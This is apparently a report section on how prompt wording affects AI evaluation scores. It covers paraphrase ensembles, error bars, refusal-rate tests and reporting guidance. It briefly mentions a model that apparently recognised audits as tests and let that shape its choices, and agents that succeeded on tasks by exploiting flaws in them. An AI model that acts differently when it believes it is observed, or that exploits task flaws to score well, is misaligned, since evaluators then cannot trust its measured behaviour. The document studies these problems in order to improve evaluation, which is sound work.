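The cap at 1 makes agents look slightly more fragile than they are. Suppose an agent completes each of 100 tasks half the time, whatever the wording. Chance will push the ratio below 1 in some tests and above 1 in others, but the cap counts the higher ratios as 1. The average is therefore about 0.94 with one run per task, and about 0.975 with the five runs that the Princeton researchers use, rather than 1.

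Messing's reanalysis of Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives a better idea of how far scores can move. It covers 22,198 attempts by 17 models under six harnesses, and its fuller intervals separated none of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models. Some harnesses suit some models better than others, and Messing estimates the standard deviation of this effect at 3.5 points. If the effect is independent for two models, it alone would give the difference between their scores a standard deviation of about 5 points, and so a margin of error of almost ±10 points.

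The result doesn't mean that the first and last models on a leaderboard are equally capable, because neighbouring models are the hardest to tell apart. A new harness doesn't always raise scores, either. The nonprofit evaluator METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the developers' own coding agents did no better on this measure than METR's default harnesses with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

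### Searching for a better prompt

Capability testers usually exploit variation between prompts to get the best performance from a model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* tells its researchers to try every prompting technique that could improve performance, fix egregious failures, and report both positive and negative results. It also asks what attackers with different levels of skill and computing power could achieve. The institute acknowledges that current methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks, so the prompt that worked best for an older model may underestimate a newer model's capabilities.

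Developers make similar commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's promise to use fine-tuning, prompt optimisation and whatever tools maximise performance, with the same level of resources as the relevant attackers. The review criticises the company for not specifying what resources it assumes attackers have.

Outside testers also depend on what developers tell them. A score's margin of error doesn't account for better prompts that nobody tried, and in its evaluation of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR relied partly on OpenAI's assurance that it hadn't overlooked any elicitation techniques.

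### A score on both sides of the line

Suppose a developer decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it scores 60% on a knowledge test. The developer tests a model with five prompts. The refusal rate changes from prompt to prompt, but the model is always correct on 70% of the questions it answers.

| Prompt | Refused | Correct among answered | Raw score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 25% | 70% | 52.5% |
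| B | 20% | 70% | 56.0% |
| C | 20% | 70% | 56.0% |
| D | 15% | 70% | 59.5% |
| E | 5% | 70% | 66.5% |
| Average | 17% | 70% | 58.1% |

The average score is below the line, and the best prompt's score is above it. Someone who picks one of these prompts at random can expect correct answers to about 58% of the questions. But the average doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because the model answered 66.5% of the questions correctly under prompt E. The developer should confirm that result on new questions, since the highest of several scores is usually partly luck. If the score under prompt E is still above the line, the model has crossed it.

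The decision would be harder if the model had answered every question and made fewer mistakes under prompt E. The best score would still show what the model can do, but its relevance would depend on who could find such a prompt. Anyone could copy a single sentence like the one in Meta's test. If prompt E had taken specialists several weeks to develop, the score would matter for a threshold about well-resourced attackers but perhaps not for one about novices.

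In the table's example, however, the average is below 60% only because the model refuses. A developer who used that average to justify releasing the model without stronger safeguards would be relying on refusals that users can mostly avoid by switching to prompt E. If the weights were downloadable, users could also retrain the model to stop refusing.

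## Whether averaging over paraphrases gives more trustworthy conclusions

Testers measuring refusal rates or stated values often want an average over prompts. On the measurement-error view, a paraphrase ensemble, which combines results from several wordings, should estimate that average better than a single wording. An average is the wrong measure for a developer who wants to know what a model can do at its best.

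Several tests can show whether averaging over paraphrases makes conclusions more trustworthy. A 95% interval should contain the target about 95% of the time, and a second team that writes its own paraphrases should rank the models in the same order. A developer who tries many setups should gain little by publishing the most flattering one. Where there is an outside standard, such as human labels or an answer key, the combined score should agree with it more closely than a score from a single wording does. Passing one test doesn't guarantee passing the others. For example, using five wordings with one biased judge can give repeatable results that are all wrong.

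### Chatbot Arena with model judges

Messing had three judge models pick the winners of 4,676 matches from Chatbot Arena, where people normally choose the better of two models' answers. Each judge used five versions of the instructions, for a total of 15 setups. With 2,000 matches, the usual 95% interval contained the target only 78% of the time. An interval that included prompt and judge variance contained it at least 95% of the time. This second interval was somewhat too wide for the target because it also accounted for judges outside the panel of three.

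Messing then estimated what a developer would gain by submitting 27 equally good variants of a model and publishing only the best score. Meta reportedly tested that many private variants on the site before it launched Llama 4. With one prompt and one judge, the expected gain was 56 Elo points, which implies a 58% win rate against an equally good model.

| How the benchmark scores each match | Expected gain from the best of 27 |
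| --- | --- |
| One judge, one prompt | 56 Elo |
| One judge, five prompts | 46 Elo |
| Three judges, one prompt | 46 Elo |
| Three judges, five prompts | 32 Elo |
| Human votes | 45 Elo |

The gain is proportional to the standard deviation of the noise, so we can square these numbers to find how much variance each step removed. Averaging over prompts removed about a third of the variance, averaging over judges another third, and doing both two-thirds. Wording mattered as much as the choice of judge here, but it doesn't always. In a simulation based on ratings of political ideology, Messing found that averaging over eight prompts cut a developer's gain by 12%, while averaging over three judges cut it by 30%.

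Some of the gain comes from the limited number of matches, not from wording, which is why human votes can also be gamed. Arena, which runs the site, puts the gain from human votes much lower, at about 11 Elo after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and notes that it shrinks to zero as fresh votes arrive. This answers the concern well for human votes but less well for a benchmark with a fixed judge and prompt, because a variant that happens to suit them will keep its advantage on new matches.

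### Agreement with people

Combining verdicts also raised agreement with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, by 1.3 or 5.5 percentage points depending on the comparison. In another test, Messing used 50 model responses about state institutions. Nine people had judged which country each response favoured. Single setups matched the human majority 76.3% of the time on average, ranging from 66% to 84%. Averaging over judges and temperatures raised this to 80%, which beat 73% of the single setups. The gain is encouraging but amounts to about two of the 50 responses, and the recommended average didn't include different wordings.

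Subasic and colleagues provide better evidence about wording. On three datasets with human scores, a judge's scores under the default instructions correlated with the human scores at 0.42, 0.47 and 0.49. Averaging the judge's scores over five equivalent instructions raised the correlations to 0.54, 0.55 and 0.54.

A stricter rule, which accepts a score only if more than half of the wordings produce it, did better still, with correlations of 0.55 to 0.63. But it leaves out the hard cases, where no score has a majority. These made up about 41% of cases when the judge used a scale instead of a yes or no. When the researchers filled these gaps with the average, the result was worse than plain averaging on two of the three datasets.

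Some of the improvement may come from asking five times rather than from varying the wording. Subasic and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare paraphrasing with sending the default instructions five times at a higher temperature, which would take the same number of queries.

All these results concern the instructions to a judge. None of the experiments measured how often a model refuses in real use, which would be the natural outside standard for a refusal rate. The case for averaging over reworded requests therefore rests more on the statistical argument than on a direct check.

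### What the extra calls buy

In Messing's AILuminate data, the returns from adding prompts, judges and repeats diminish quickly. Compared with a baseline of 141 items with one prompt, one judge and no repeats, using three prompts and three judges required nine times as many scores and cut the standard error by 49%. The full design, with five prompts, three judges and eight repeats, required 120 times as many scores as the baseline and cut the standard error by only another 3%.

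If all nine verdicts on an item had been independent, the standard error would have fallen by 67%. It fell by less because averaging over prompts and judges doesn't reduce the variation between items. Most of the improvement probably came from averaging over judges, since disagreement between them accounted for far more of the variance than the wording of their instructions did.

Testers can also reserve the extra calls for doubtful cases. Subasic and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict whether the first verdict would match the consensus of all five wordings, and ran the other wordings only when it predicted a mismatch. This cut the average from five calls to about two and preserved 86% of the decisions.

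### More items or more wordings

The variance formula from the measurement-error argument shows how to divide a fixed budget. Suppose a tester can afford 2,000 calls to a model that refuses about 80% of requests. In squared percentage points, let the item variance be 1,200, and let the interaction and run noise add up to 400. If every request runs under every template, the variance of the score is

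1,200/requests + template variance/templates + 400/2,000

The last term is the same however the tester divides the calls between requests and templates. The sum of the other two is smallest when they are equal. If templates have a standard deviation of 4 points (a variance of 16), the two terms are roughly equal with 400 requests and five templates, since 1,200/400 = 3 and 16/5 = 3.2.

| Use of 2,000 calls | Standard error, templates vary by 4 points | Standard error, templates vary by 1 point |
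| --- | --- | --- |
| 2,000 requests, one template | 4.1 | 1.3 |
| 1,000 requests, two templates | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 400 requests, five templates | 2.5 | 1.8 |
| 200 requests, ten templates | 2.8 | 2.5 |
| 2,000 requests split among 20 templates | 1.3 | 0.9 |

If templates vary by only 1 point, repeating requests under several templates wastes calls that would be better spent on new requests.

The design in the last row avoids the trade-off. The tester divides the 2,000 requests at random into 20 groups of 100 and gives each group its own template. Every call then goes to a new request, and the templates still average out. The interval is also easy to calculate. The 20 group rates vary with both requests and templates, so their standard deviation divided by the square root of 20 gives the standard error.

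This design needs many requests, and it can't show whether the model refused a particular request because of its content or its wording. A tester with 89 agent tasks or 200 secret biology questions can't simply write thousands more, and may have to run the same items under several templates. If the goal is to measure performance on exactly those items, the item term drops out of the formula. Extra wordings are then the best use of the budget, as in Messing's simulation with a fixed pool of 200 questions. In that simulation, the usual intervals contained the true value 91 to 93% of the time, compared with at least 98% for intervals that accounted for variation in wording.

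To use the formula, a tester first has to estimate the variances. Messing suggests a pilot with at least 30 items, three prompts and five repeats, which is at least 450 calls in total. In simulations, this approach identified the most useful change to the design 98% of the time.

### Five wordings, four degrees of freedom

A small ensemble of templates is much better for improving the average score than for estimating its uncertainty. To estimate the variance between five templates, the tester measures how far each score lies from their average. These deviations must add up to zero, so any four determine the fifth, and the variance estimate is based on only four independent pieces of information, or degrees of freedom.

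A confidence interval has to be wider when the tester estimates the standard deviation from only a few results. If the standard deviation is well known, a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way. If the tester estimates it from independent results, the multiplier is 2.09 with 20 results, 2.78 with five and 4.30 with three. Messing found that intervals based on only three prompts contained the target 80 to 90% of the time unless they allowed for the small number. Messing corrected for this with a parametric bootstrap, which simulates many evaluations from the estimated variances and uses the spread of their results to set the interval.

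Using more templates gives a better estimate of how much scores vary across paraphrases. With five templates and an observed standard deviation of 4 points, the earlier range for the true standard deviation was 2.4 to 11.5 points. With 20 templates and the same observed value, it narrows to between 3.0 and 5.8. Running ten times as many requests through the same five templates would measure each template's score more precisely, but there would still be only five scores from which to estimate the variation.

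### ReliableEval

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025), in *ReliableEval*, offer a recipe for deciding how many wordings to use:

1. The tester chooses an acceptable error and an acceptable risk of exceeding it. The researchers suggest one percentage point and 10%.
2. The tester defines the set of acceptable prompts, which can differ in phrasing, spacing, option labels or the order of examples. The method treats them all as equally likely.
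3. The tester runs a fairly cheap reference model under many of these prompts, such as 100, and treats the average as the true value. The tester then draws many smaller subsets of the 100 scores and finds the smallest subset size for which 95% of the subset averages are within the acceptable error.
4. The tester runs every model under that number of randomly chosen prompts and reports the median and the spread.

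The third step allows only a 5% risk, which is slightly stricter than the first step requires. If errors follow a bell curve, the required number of prompts is about (1.96 × standard deviation / acceptable error)², where the standard deviation is that of scores across prompts. For an acceptable error of one point, that is four prompts if the standard deviation is 1 point, 16 if it is 2 points and 62 if it is 4.

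The recipe can give too few prompts for a very sensitive model, because the subsets come from the same 100 prompts that define the true value. A subset of all 100 would therefore have no error. At a standard deviation of 4 points, the recipe would give about 39 prompts instead of 62.

Lior and colleagues also require the estimated variance to be within 0.01 of the true value, for scores between 0 and 1. The largest variance they found was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would meet this requirement. Their method can therefore produce a reliable average with an unreliable error bar.

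The tests covered five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and three knowledge benchmarks. The standard deviation across prompts ranged from under 1 point to about 7, and the models' scores often overlapped so much that no model was clearly best. On one benchmark, the most sensitive model had 17 times the variance of the least sensitive, so it would need about 17 times as many prompts for the same precision. The choice of reference model therefore matters a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B gave a safe upper limit for Llama 3.3 70B, but the two models are closely related.

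### PromptEval

PromptEval, the 2024 method that Maia Polo and colleagues used to estimate quantiles over many templates, needs far fewer calls. Suppose a tester has 100 templates and 400 questions, or 40,000 possible combinations, but can make only 800 calls, which allows eight questions per template. If the model answers 80% correctly, a score based on eight answers has a standard error of about 14 points. The 100 scores would therefore vary widely even if all the templates were equally good.

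PromptEval reduces this noise by using what the answers have in common. It first spreads the calls evenly. At each step, it picks one of the templates with the fewest answers so far and pairs it with one of the least-used questions. It then fits a model in which

chance of a correct answer = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − β))

where θ measures how helpful the template is and β how hard the question is. If θ − β is 1, the chance is 73%. A template that is half a unit more helpful raises it to 82%. Because every answer to a question helps to estimate its difficulty, a template that happened to get eight easy questions won't look better than it is.

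To get more out of the data, the method can also predict θ from a template's text, using features such as its line breaks or the numbers a sentence encoder assigns to it. Finally, it fills in the missing answers with their predicted chances, calculates a score for each template, and takes the median or any other quantile of these scores.

The researchers could estimate the median accurately with 200 calls, under 1% of the combinations on MMLU, but they needed more calls to estimate the extremes. A single θ also can't describe a template that makes a model refuse some requests more often and others less often.

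PromptEval and ReliableEval both leave the choice of prompts to the tester. They can show how well a sample represents a given set of prompts, but not whether that set was sensible.

### How an ensemble can mislead

Paraphrases written by the same model share its habits of wording, so their effects on the score are likely to be correlated. Suppose each template shifts the score by about 4 points, and the shifts of any two templates have a correlation of 0.25. The average over five templates then has a standard error of 2.5 points, and even an unlimited number of templates would only reduce it to 2.0. A tester who estimated the standard error from the spread of the five scores would get about 1.5, because the shared shift moves all the scores together and doesn't affect their spread.

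*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) reports a small experiment on this problem, using machine-written descriptions of what individual features inside a model respond to. When the researchers had a different model paraphrase the descriptions, the apparent reliability of the scores changed. With GPT-4o mini's paraphrases, agreement on one of four metrics was only 0.328, where 1 is perfect, and the interval included zero. Testers can reduce this dependence on the paraphrasing model by using paraphrases from several models and some human writers.

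Paraphrases that change the task can also distort the average, especially in small ensembles. Mizrahi and colleagues discarded about one in ten automatic paraphrases of their simple tasks, yet concluded that manual checking wasn't necessary. That may be reasonable with 200 paraphrases per task, where a few invalid ones hardly affect the average. With five paraphrases and the same error rate, the chance that at least one is invalid is 41%, and each invalid paraphrase makes up a fifth of the average.

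An average can also hide items on which the wordings split evenly. A model that refuses half of the requests under every wording and answers the rest has the same refusal rate as one that refuses every request under half of its wordings, but only the first lets users learn which requests it will help with. Taking a majority vote on each request makes this difference harder to see, because a request refused under three of five wordings counts the same as one refused under all five.

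Averaging over paraphrases also doesn't correct a biased judge. If the judge misses a fifth of harmful replies, a model with a true rate of 10% will score about 8% under any number of wordings. Extra wordings only narrow the interval around 8%. They also don't make up for missing topics. Messing gives the example of a toxicity test that omits coded hate speech, which can be very precise about the content it covers but doesn't measure the kind it omits.

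### When one template is enough

Many testers only want to know which of several models is best. They can give every model the same template and hope that its effect cancels out. Whether this works depends on how far apart the models' scores are and how much the template's effect differs between models.

Suppose one model is truly 3 points better than another, and the measured difference between them varies across templates with a standard deviation of 4 points. If there are no other errors, a single template ranks the models in the wrong order 23% of the time, and two teams using different templates disagree about which model is better 35% of the time. If each team averages over five templates, they disagree only 9% of the time. For models 10 points apart, a single template gives the right order more than 99% of the time, so averaging adds almost nothing.

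Published rankings fit this pattern. Paraphrasing barely changed the ranking of the models Lunardi and colleagues tested, which differed widely in accuracy. In Maia Polo and colleagues' MMLU data, Llama 3 70B ranked first among 15 models with all 100 templates. But when the researchers varied the instructions to a judge evaluating four models of similar ability, 36% of the templates changed the ranking.

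*MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, falls in between. Changing the prompt typically moved a model's overall score by about 14% of the gap between the best and worst of 15 models. The top and bottom groups stayed apart, but individual models moved by up to seven places. About one pair of models in six swapped order (Kendall's tau, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap, was 0.68). The three prompts differed in how specific they were, so plain paraphrases would probably have caused fewer swaps.

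Having an answer key doesn't guarantee a stable ranking either. Subasic and colleagues ranked four models under five versions of a judge's instructions. When the judge checked answers to reading questions against a key, pairs of models kept their order only 59% of the time (Kendall's tau of 0.18). When it rated everyday conversations, the ranking never changed. The models' scores may have been closer together on the reading questions.

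A stable ranking also doesn't make the scores reliable. *AlienBench* (2026), which measures the originality of models' outputs, treats two wordings as interchangeable only if their rank correlation is high and the average shift in scores is small. Rankings under its six wordings mostly agreed more than chance would predict. Yet Mistral Large 4 scored 5.16 under the original wording and up to 7.97 under the others, a shift of more than a quarter of the scale, so a single wording would be a poor basis for deciding whether that model had passed a threshold.

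Developers can also tune their models to a fixed public template. They gain less from this if testers keep some equivalent templates private and use them for the final comparison.

A tester who prefers a single wording can check it by running one paraphrase of each item, which only doubles the number of calls, and reporting the change in the average with an uncertainty interval. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) does this for questions about whether to protect a living thing or an object first, such as a dog or a watercolour left in the rain. Across 262 pairs of prompts, none of the four models showed a statistically reliable change. This check can detect a shift in the average that is large compared with the interval. But one model wrote all the paraphrases in this study, so it can't show how much the result would vary with another writer.

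## What evaluators report and what a full report would contain

Published scores rarely come with even one paraphrase check. Messing surveyed ten benchmarks and found none that separated out prompt variance. Chatbot Arena and AlpacaEval, which compare models' answers in pairs, publish intervals that account only for the choice of items. The first version of AILuminate combined several judges. Since version 1.2 it has used a single evaluator that always labels a given reply the same way. This removes the judge's run-to-run noise, but any tendency of the evaluator to be strict or lenient still affects every score.

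Developers' own reports have similar gaps. Meta tried six prompts, but its intervals cover questions and reruns under only one. In the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI resamples the attempts at each problem and acknowledges, in a passage Messing quotes, that this can make intervals too narrow. If a model solves a problem in all three attempts, every resample also contains three successes, so the problem adds nothing to the interval's width. But a model that solves the problem only 80% of the time has a 51% chance of three successes in a row. Resampling also can't measure the effect of wording if every attempt used the same prompt.

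Anthropic reports a margin of ±0.73 points on Claude Fable 5.1's harmless-response rate, which is about what the usual 95% interval would give for 3,600 independent replies. If a feature the prompts share, such as a house style, shifted the rate with a standard deviation of 1 point, the full margin would be ±2.1 points.

Anthropic does measure some other effects of the test setup. *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that changing only the computing infrastructure can move coding scores by more than the few points that often separate the top models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 also covers evaluation awareness. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. But cheema objects that the card contains little about how much the model's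 behaviour changed, or in which direction (*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, 2026). Testers could investigate this by running the same requests with and without the cues that suggest a test.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) asks outside testers to say whether they are estimating a capability ceiling, testing safeguards or comparing systems. It also asks them to describe the system, the budget, the elicitation methods and their checks for problems such as refusals and leaked answers. OpenAI counts prompts as part of the harness, so a tester who follows this advice would describe the prompt but wouldn't have to try another wording. The playbook leaves open how to test propensities.

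### What official guidance asks for

The fullest official treatment of error bars is NIST's report AI 800-3, by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*. It uses a generalized linear mixed model to estimate generalized accuracy, the kind that covers similar questions as well as those in the test. In simplified form:

log-odds of a correct answer = model's ability − question's difficulty

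The statistical model treats the difficulties as random. Keller and colleagues applied it to 22 language models on three benchmarks and split the variance into two sources, differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question. For example, a set of models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, but they answered questions about tables more consistently than questions about logical fallacies.

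Neither component separates out the effect of wording. If every question uses the same template, the estimated ability includes the template's effect, and the tester can't detect it from the results. If the tester changes the template between runs, its effect looks like inconsistency on individual questions. The tester can add a wording term to the formula, but must test several wordings to estimate it.

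HiBayES, a framework from Britain's AI Security Institute (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), fits hierarchical Bayesian models, which start from an assumption about how much a factor is likely to vary and update it with the data. With only five wordings, the estimate would still depend noticeably on the starting assumption, so a tester should publish that assumption too.

NIST's advice on running benchmarks, AI 800-2, still seems to be a draft. NIST announced it in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments until 31 March. NIST has since issued a separate draft on measuring how much AI improves people's ability to do a task, announced in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

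In the January draft, NIST discusses prompt sensitivity and sensitivity analyses. It cautions that a statistical analysis may not account for factors such as prompt format, which "may introduce random or systematic variations". It adds together two sources of variation, the randomness of a model's replies and the choice of test items. Researchers at Princeton University responded that prompt sensitivity is more pervasive than the draft suggests. They want testers to rephrase prompts systematically, run each task several times and report how performance changes. Their comment gives no size for the effect, so it supports measuring the effect more than making any particular correction.

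The July 2026 *Best Practice* guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends that testers record their prompt templates, run several trials per item, report uncertainty and check judges against human labels. It also recommends worst-case statistics for assessing risk. It doesn't recommend reporting how scores vary across equivalent wordings, and refusal tests are outside its scope.

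*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation department (ISED), says that the language and writing style of prompts can determine the result. But it defines a confidence interval as the range of scores to expect from a different set of similar questions, such as 74% to 89% for a model that gets 83 out of 100. A tester could follow this advice exactly and still publish an interval that doesn't account for variation in prompt style.

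### A model report for a refusal test

Suppose a tester wants to know how often a model refuses to help with petty deception, such as forging a doctor's note. The tester describes each of 200 requests in one line and gives the list to eight people. Each person writes a short template and puts all 200 requests into their own words, without seeing the others' versions. Each "wording" in the table is one person's complete set, and all the numbers are invented.

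| Part of the report | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Target quantity | Average refusal rate over requests of this kind and over wordings that similar writers would produce |
| Set of wordings | Eight writers, 1,600 prompts, all fixed before the first run |
| Equivalence check | Two readers rejected 96 prompts (6%), which the writers replaced |
| Average refusal rate | 82% ± 5.1 points |
| Range over wordings | 76% to 87% |
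| Flip rate between two wordings | 9.4% on average |
| Flip rate for identical text | 3.0% (6 of 200 requests) |
| Union rate | The model complied with 30% of requests under at least one of eight wordings |
| Judge variation | 80% with a second judge; 81% to 83% with reworded instructions |
| Average after correction with 200 human labels | 79.5% ± 5.9 points |

The two readers compare each prompt with its one-line description before anyone runs the model. If they saw the replies first, they might reject the wordings that gave awkward results.

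The margin of ±5.1 is calculated from three terms, all in squared percentage points. The requests' average refusal rates have a variance of 1,069, which divided by 200 requests is 5.3. The eight wordings' refusal rates (76, 79, 80, 82, 83, 84, 85 and 87%) have a variance of 12.6, which divided by eight is 1.6. Both terms include run noise and the interaction between requests and wordings, so the tester subtracts 0.3 to avoid counting these twice. The total is 6.6, and its square root is the standard error, 2.6 points.

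With only one of these wordings, the usual margin would be about ±5.3, but the full margin would be ±8.2. Eight wordings make the estimate more precise, and most of the remaining uncertainty then comes from the limited number of requests.

The margin for the refusal rate on these 200 requests alone would be ±3.0. Treating the eight wordings as eight reruns of the same test would give ±1.1, which is far too narrow.

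A report should give the second figure alongside the flip rate because some labels change even when the wording doesn't. To measure how often this happens, the tester picks one wording of each request at random and sends it again unchanged. Suppose the model refuses a request with probability p under one wording and q under another. The labels for the two wordings differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). When the tester repeats the same wording, the labels differ with probability p(1 − p) + q(1 − q), averaged over the two wordings. Subtracting this average from the first probability leaves (p − q)².

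The gap between 9.4% and 3.0% therefore estimates the average squared difference in refusal probability, 0.064. Its square root is 0.25, so two wordings of a request typically differ by about 25 percentage points in their chance of refusal. This average hides large differences between requests, since the model refused 140 under every wording, complied with 16 under every wording, and varied only on the other 44. The 3.0% noise estimate is rough, because six flips in 200 are compatible with a true rate of about 1% to 6%.

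To check the judge, the tester has people label 200 randomly chosen replies, one per request. They find that the judge wrongly classified seient replies as refusals and two as compliance. The judge's refusal rate is therefore about 2.5 points too high, and subtracting this gives 79.5%. This correction is a simple form of prediction-powered inference, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests as one technique. The margin grows to ±5.9 because 200 labels give only a rough estimate of the judge's error. The tester should report the corrected figure as the main result.

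People should also read the replies behind the union rate. If they confirm compliance for 54 of the 60 flagged requests, the rate falls from 30% to 27%. The 27% may still be too low, because they haven't read the replies that the judge called refusals.

A refusal test also needs a matching set of harmless requests, written by the same people and analyzed with the same calculations. Anthropic's *What we look for in a wellbeing evaluation* likewise asks grant applicants to count both harm and over-refusal as failures.

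### Changes for values and capability thresholds

For stated values, the main figure becomes the model's average position, and the report must list the answer options offered, including any neutral one. Half of the statements should be reversed so that a tendency to agree isn't mistaken for an opinion. The share of questions on which the model takes both sides replaces the union rate and must also be reported with the number of wordings. If testers will use the score to rank models, they should compare the spread across wordings with the differences between models. If they will use it to describe a product, the wordings should come from people who use that product.

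Testing against a capability threshold usually requires measuring the model's best credible performance instead of its average. The report should then list every prompt the tester tried, count refusals separately, and give the best prompt's score on items not used to choose it. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests keeping 20 to 30% of items for this final test, which is at most 60 questions from a secret test of 200. If the model gets 65% of those 60 right, the 95% interval runs from about 53% to 77%, which is too wide to show whether the model has passed a 60% threshold.

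The network calls its percentages a rule of thumb. A tester with only 200 secret questions could choose the prompt using harmless questions about the same subject and keep all 200 for the final test, which would cut the margin of error from ±12 to about ±7 points. However, a prompt that works well on the harmless questions may work less well on the secret ones. Testing a few paraphrases of the chosen prompt would also show whether the result depends on its exact wording, which matters when the threshold concerns people with little skill in writing prompts.

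A full report should also state the token budget. OpenAI cites a cybersecurity test by Britain's AI Security Institute in which raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the higher limit. OpenAI recommends describing such a score as a lower bound. Its playbook also reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4's time horizon at about 13 hours, then at about 6 hours after excluding successes that exploited flaws in the tasks. Without that check, a margin of error for prompt wording would have been of little use.

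### With a small budget

A tester limited to 300 calls can still average over wordings by splitting the requests among them. The tester randomly assigns 25 of the 200 requests to each of eight colleagues, who each write a template and their assigned requests. If the model behaves as in the full example, the margin will be about ±7 points.

The other 100 calls go to 50 randomly chosen requests. A second colleague rewords each one, and the tester sends the new version and resends the original. If the label changes with the rewording for five requests, the flip rate is 10%, with an interval from about 4% to 21%. That result would rule out a very high flip rate but wouldn't distinguish a small wording effect from run noise. The tester should leave out the union rate, since two wordings are too few to learn much about users who keep rephrasing.

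Any money left over may be better spent on judges, which can relabel stored replies without new calls to the tested model. For the AILuminate data, Messing projected that using fewer items and more varied judges would cut the standard error by 9% at the same cost. A person should also label at least 50 replies by hand, because several judges can share the same bias.

### Cost, leaks and freedom to choose

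The full example needs 1,800 calls to the tested model, compared with 200 for a single run. For short replies, people's time will often cost more than the calls. Writing 1,600 prompts at a minute each takes about 27 hours, and the two readers then have to check them. That much work is reasonable for a score used to decide whether to release a model, but excessive for a routine check during training. For long agent tasks, the runs themselves may be expensive, so a tester could randomly assign equivalent instructions to the runs already planned.

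Publishing more wordings also gives developers more test material to train on. ISED recommends holding back part of any test set, and says that only withholding a large proportion can substantially reduce this risk. For hazardous subjects, it suggests describing how testers built and validated the questions, perhaps with artificial examples, instead of releasing the questions themselves. A tester can likewise publish the instructions given to the writers, the rejection rate and the results for each wording without printing the prompts.

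Keeping four of the eight wordings private would also let evaluators check for tuning. If a model refuses much more often under the public wordings, its developer may have trained it on them. But with wordings as varied as those in the example, the difference between two groups of four has a margin of about ±6 points even without tuning. Evaluators could remove some of this noise by comparing the difference with that of an older model tested on the same wordings before any became public. Private wordings also don't stay fully private once a tester sends them to a developer's servers.

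The most serious objection is that extra wordings give testers more results to choose from. Messing cites a 2025 study in which Baumann and colleagues examined research that used language models to label data. They found that someone acting in bad faith could have reversed the direction of 68% of the statistically significant effects by choosing the model and prompt. In the refusal example, a tester who published only the result from the most flattering wording would report 87% instead of 82%, and one who dropped the two least flattering wordings as "invalid" would report 83.5%.

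Testers can prevent much of this by committing to the wordings, the rejection rules and the main calculation before they get access to the model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science considers such preregistration best practice, and *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for it. A tester might still choose writers likely to produce favourable wordings. To make that harder, an outside group could collect a larger pool and draw the eight sets from it at random. If the tester finds a faulty wording after the run, they can publish the average with and without it.
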